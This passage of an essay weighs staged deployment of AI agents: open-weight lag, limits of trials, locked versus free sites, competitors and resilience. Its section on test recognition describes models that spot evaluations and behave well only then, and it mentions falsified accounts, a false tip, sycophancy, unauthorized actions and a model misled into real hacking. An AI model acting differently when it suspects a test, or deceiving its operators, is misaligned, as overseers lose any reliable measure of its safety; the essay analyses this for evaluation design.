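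Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit how long developers of closed models can keep a dangerous ability from the public. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, by Sebastian Raschka's calculation in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). If that gap persists, a developer that restricts a new hacking ability to trusted partners for a year would protect the public for only about half that time, because attackers could then download a model with a similar ability.

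These gaps are in test scores, and a model that lags on average can still match the leaders at one dangerous task. They are also gaps between public models, so the head start is longer if the closed developer tested its model internally for months before selling it.

The gap matters much less when the danger is a hidden fault in one model. Suppose a closed model sometimes falsifies accounts because of a quirk in its training. A rival's open model with the same general ability might not have that quirk, so testing the closed model slowly still protects the people who would have used it. Open models therefore weaken the case for long restrictions to prevent misuse more than the case for long trials to find faults.

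### When a model recognises a test

Even a long trial is a poor guide to wide use if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic met this problem in 2025 with Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the false tip. The company staged situations in which the model could, for example, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. In all three basic scenarios, the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test.

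Because the tests were close variants of one another, Anthropic assumed that the model also recognised them as tests in many runs where it didn't say so. The company chose not to report the full results and wrote that it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind. Good behaviour in such a test could mean that the model would behave well anywhere, or only that it found the scene unconvincing.

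Conversely, a model that believes nothing around it is real may do things it would otherwise refuse to do. In the four hacking cases, Anthropic's partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, when it was actually attacking real systems. Test results can therefore be too favourable or too alarming, and testers often can't tell which.

A clean trial is weaker evidence of safety if the agent can tell it is being tested. After 45,000 clean tasks at its five free sites, the company could put an upper bound of one in 15,000 on the rate of serious failures. But suppose the agent recognised 90% of those tasks as part of a trial and is always careful when it does. Only the other 4,500 tasks show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a trial, and the bound on its failure rate in that case is one in 1,500. If the company expanded to 100 sites and the agent no longer saw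 any signs of a trial, it could have six or seven serious failures a day. If the agent had recognised every task, the clean record would provide no bound on that rate.

An agent is less likely to recognise a trial at a barbell's free sites than in a laboratory, because the customers, invoices and payments are real. But it could still recognise the trial if only the five trial sites have a $20,000 spending limit and a reviewer for every message. Good behaviour there would then be weak evidence of how the agent would behave at other sites. The company could reduce this problem by keeping the spending limits and the reviewers when it expands, or by using the same account structure and notices at every site from the start. It should also look for faults in ways that don't depend on the agent's behaviour, such as checking that the barriers between sites would hold if the agent tried to cross them.

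### Rivals and forgone benefits

The cases so far support strictness, since small trials missed faults and reversals came late. But the barbell also keeps 95 sites locked, which has its own risks.

The locks apply only to the company that chooses them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both slowed or paused some training and releases, but neither is stopping. A smaller company has even less influence on what its competitors do.

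Suppose the company's customers face an average permission of 0.05, and a competitor gives its own agent 0.5 at every office. If 11% of the customers move to the competitor for faster service, the average permission faced by the original customers doubles to about 0.1. Uniform caution with the same average has the same weakness, but the barbell may lose more customers, because locked offices offer none of the agent's speed while uniform caution gives everyone a little. Staff at locked offices may also start pasting customer records into chatbots on their own phones, which exposes the company with no limit on the exposure and no record of it.

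A company can still have good reason to hold back when a competitor is reckless. Its safeguards protect the customers who stay, which matters if the likely harm falls on them. If the harm could spread through society, each developer that holds back removes some of the chances for it to start, even though others continue. The argument for relaxing safeguards to compete with a rival is strongest when customers would otherwise leave quickly and the rival's safeguards are much worse.

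Keeping sites locked also means losing benefits, which are harder to see than accidents. If Waymo's 82% figure holds on streets where its cars don't yet drive, a rule that keeps them out leaves human drivers there having 100 injury crashes for every 18 that Waymo's cars would have. Nobody can identify the people who would have been spared, or most of the patients harmed by drug lag. People are therefore more likely to blame a regulator for a crash that a driverless car causes than for several that it would have prevented.

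The size of this forgone benefit depends on having evidence that the system is better than what it replaces. Waymo has that evidence for ordinary city driving because regulators let it drive millions of miles. An untested agent that negotiates contracts has no such record, so the gains its supplier hopes for shouldn't count as a forgone benefit of the same kind. A strict default gives up more benefit as good evidence arrives, so the company needs to set a date for reviewing the 95 locked sites rather than wait for a complaint.

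### Practice with failures

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the broadest argument against strict defaults in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted trial and error with what he called trial without error, under which nobody may try something until they can show it is safe. He thought that the same technology usually brings both dangers and protections, so forbidding risky trials would also prevent people from discovering things that make them safer.

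Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means preventing predicted dangers, from resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear. He favoured anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it, and resilience in most other circumstances. People can't predict unknown failure modes, so his argument seems to count against locking most sites.

His criticism applies less well to a lock than to a specific safeguard, which wastes money if it defends against the wrong danger. A lock stops the agent from acting alone, which makes it less dangerous whatever its faults are. The lock's weakness is that staff get no practice in handling failures. After a year, staff at the five free offices may be good at spotting a strange payment, restoring records and calming an angry customer. Staff at the other 95 will have done none of this, and if the company expands,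 most failures will happen in their offices.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a related case for society as a whole. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. If they are right about the pace, locking most sites delays human and organisational change, which is the slowest part of the process. Models would keep improving while the offices, courts and police forces that have to deal with their mistakes gained little experience.

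Uniform moderate caution has an advantage here, because the agent's small mistakes would give all 100 offices some practice. Under a barbell, the company could get part of that benefit by rotating staff through the free offices. It could also plant false payments among the proposals at locked sites and see who catches them. These drills are cheap and harmless, but they prepare staff only for failures that someone has thought of.

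The philosopher Robert Goodin had already given a precautionary reply, in an argument about nuclear power that Wildavsky's book quotes and disputes. Goodin thought trial and error is suitable only if the errors are likely to be small and people can recognise and correct them quickly. Otherwise, the errors may do too much harm, or people may learn from them too late.

The AI cases vary widely by this standard. OpenAI recognised the sycophantic update within three days and could correct the model, though not its effects on users. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of the hacking cases. A dangerous ability in published weights might be obvious on the first day and still be impossible to withdraw. Goodin's conditions would therefore allow some AI systems to be tried freely and rule out others, and they depend heavily on how quickly the operator can detect a fault.

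Practice also prepares people mainly for failures that resemble earlier ones. A hundred mistaken payments would teach the company little about an agent that deliberately hides what it is doing. The people who get the practice may not have agreed to it. The Philadelphia police, for example, learned something about false tips from AI through another organisation's experiment on a website meant for murder cases.

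The reply is weakest when a company treats waiting as a safeguard in itself. A few months' lead over open models helps little unless hospitals and software maintainers use that time to fix their systems, and they need some access to capable models to find out what to fix.
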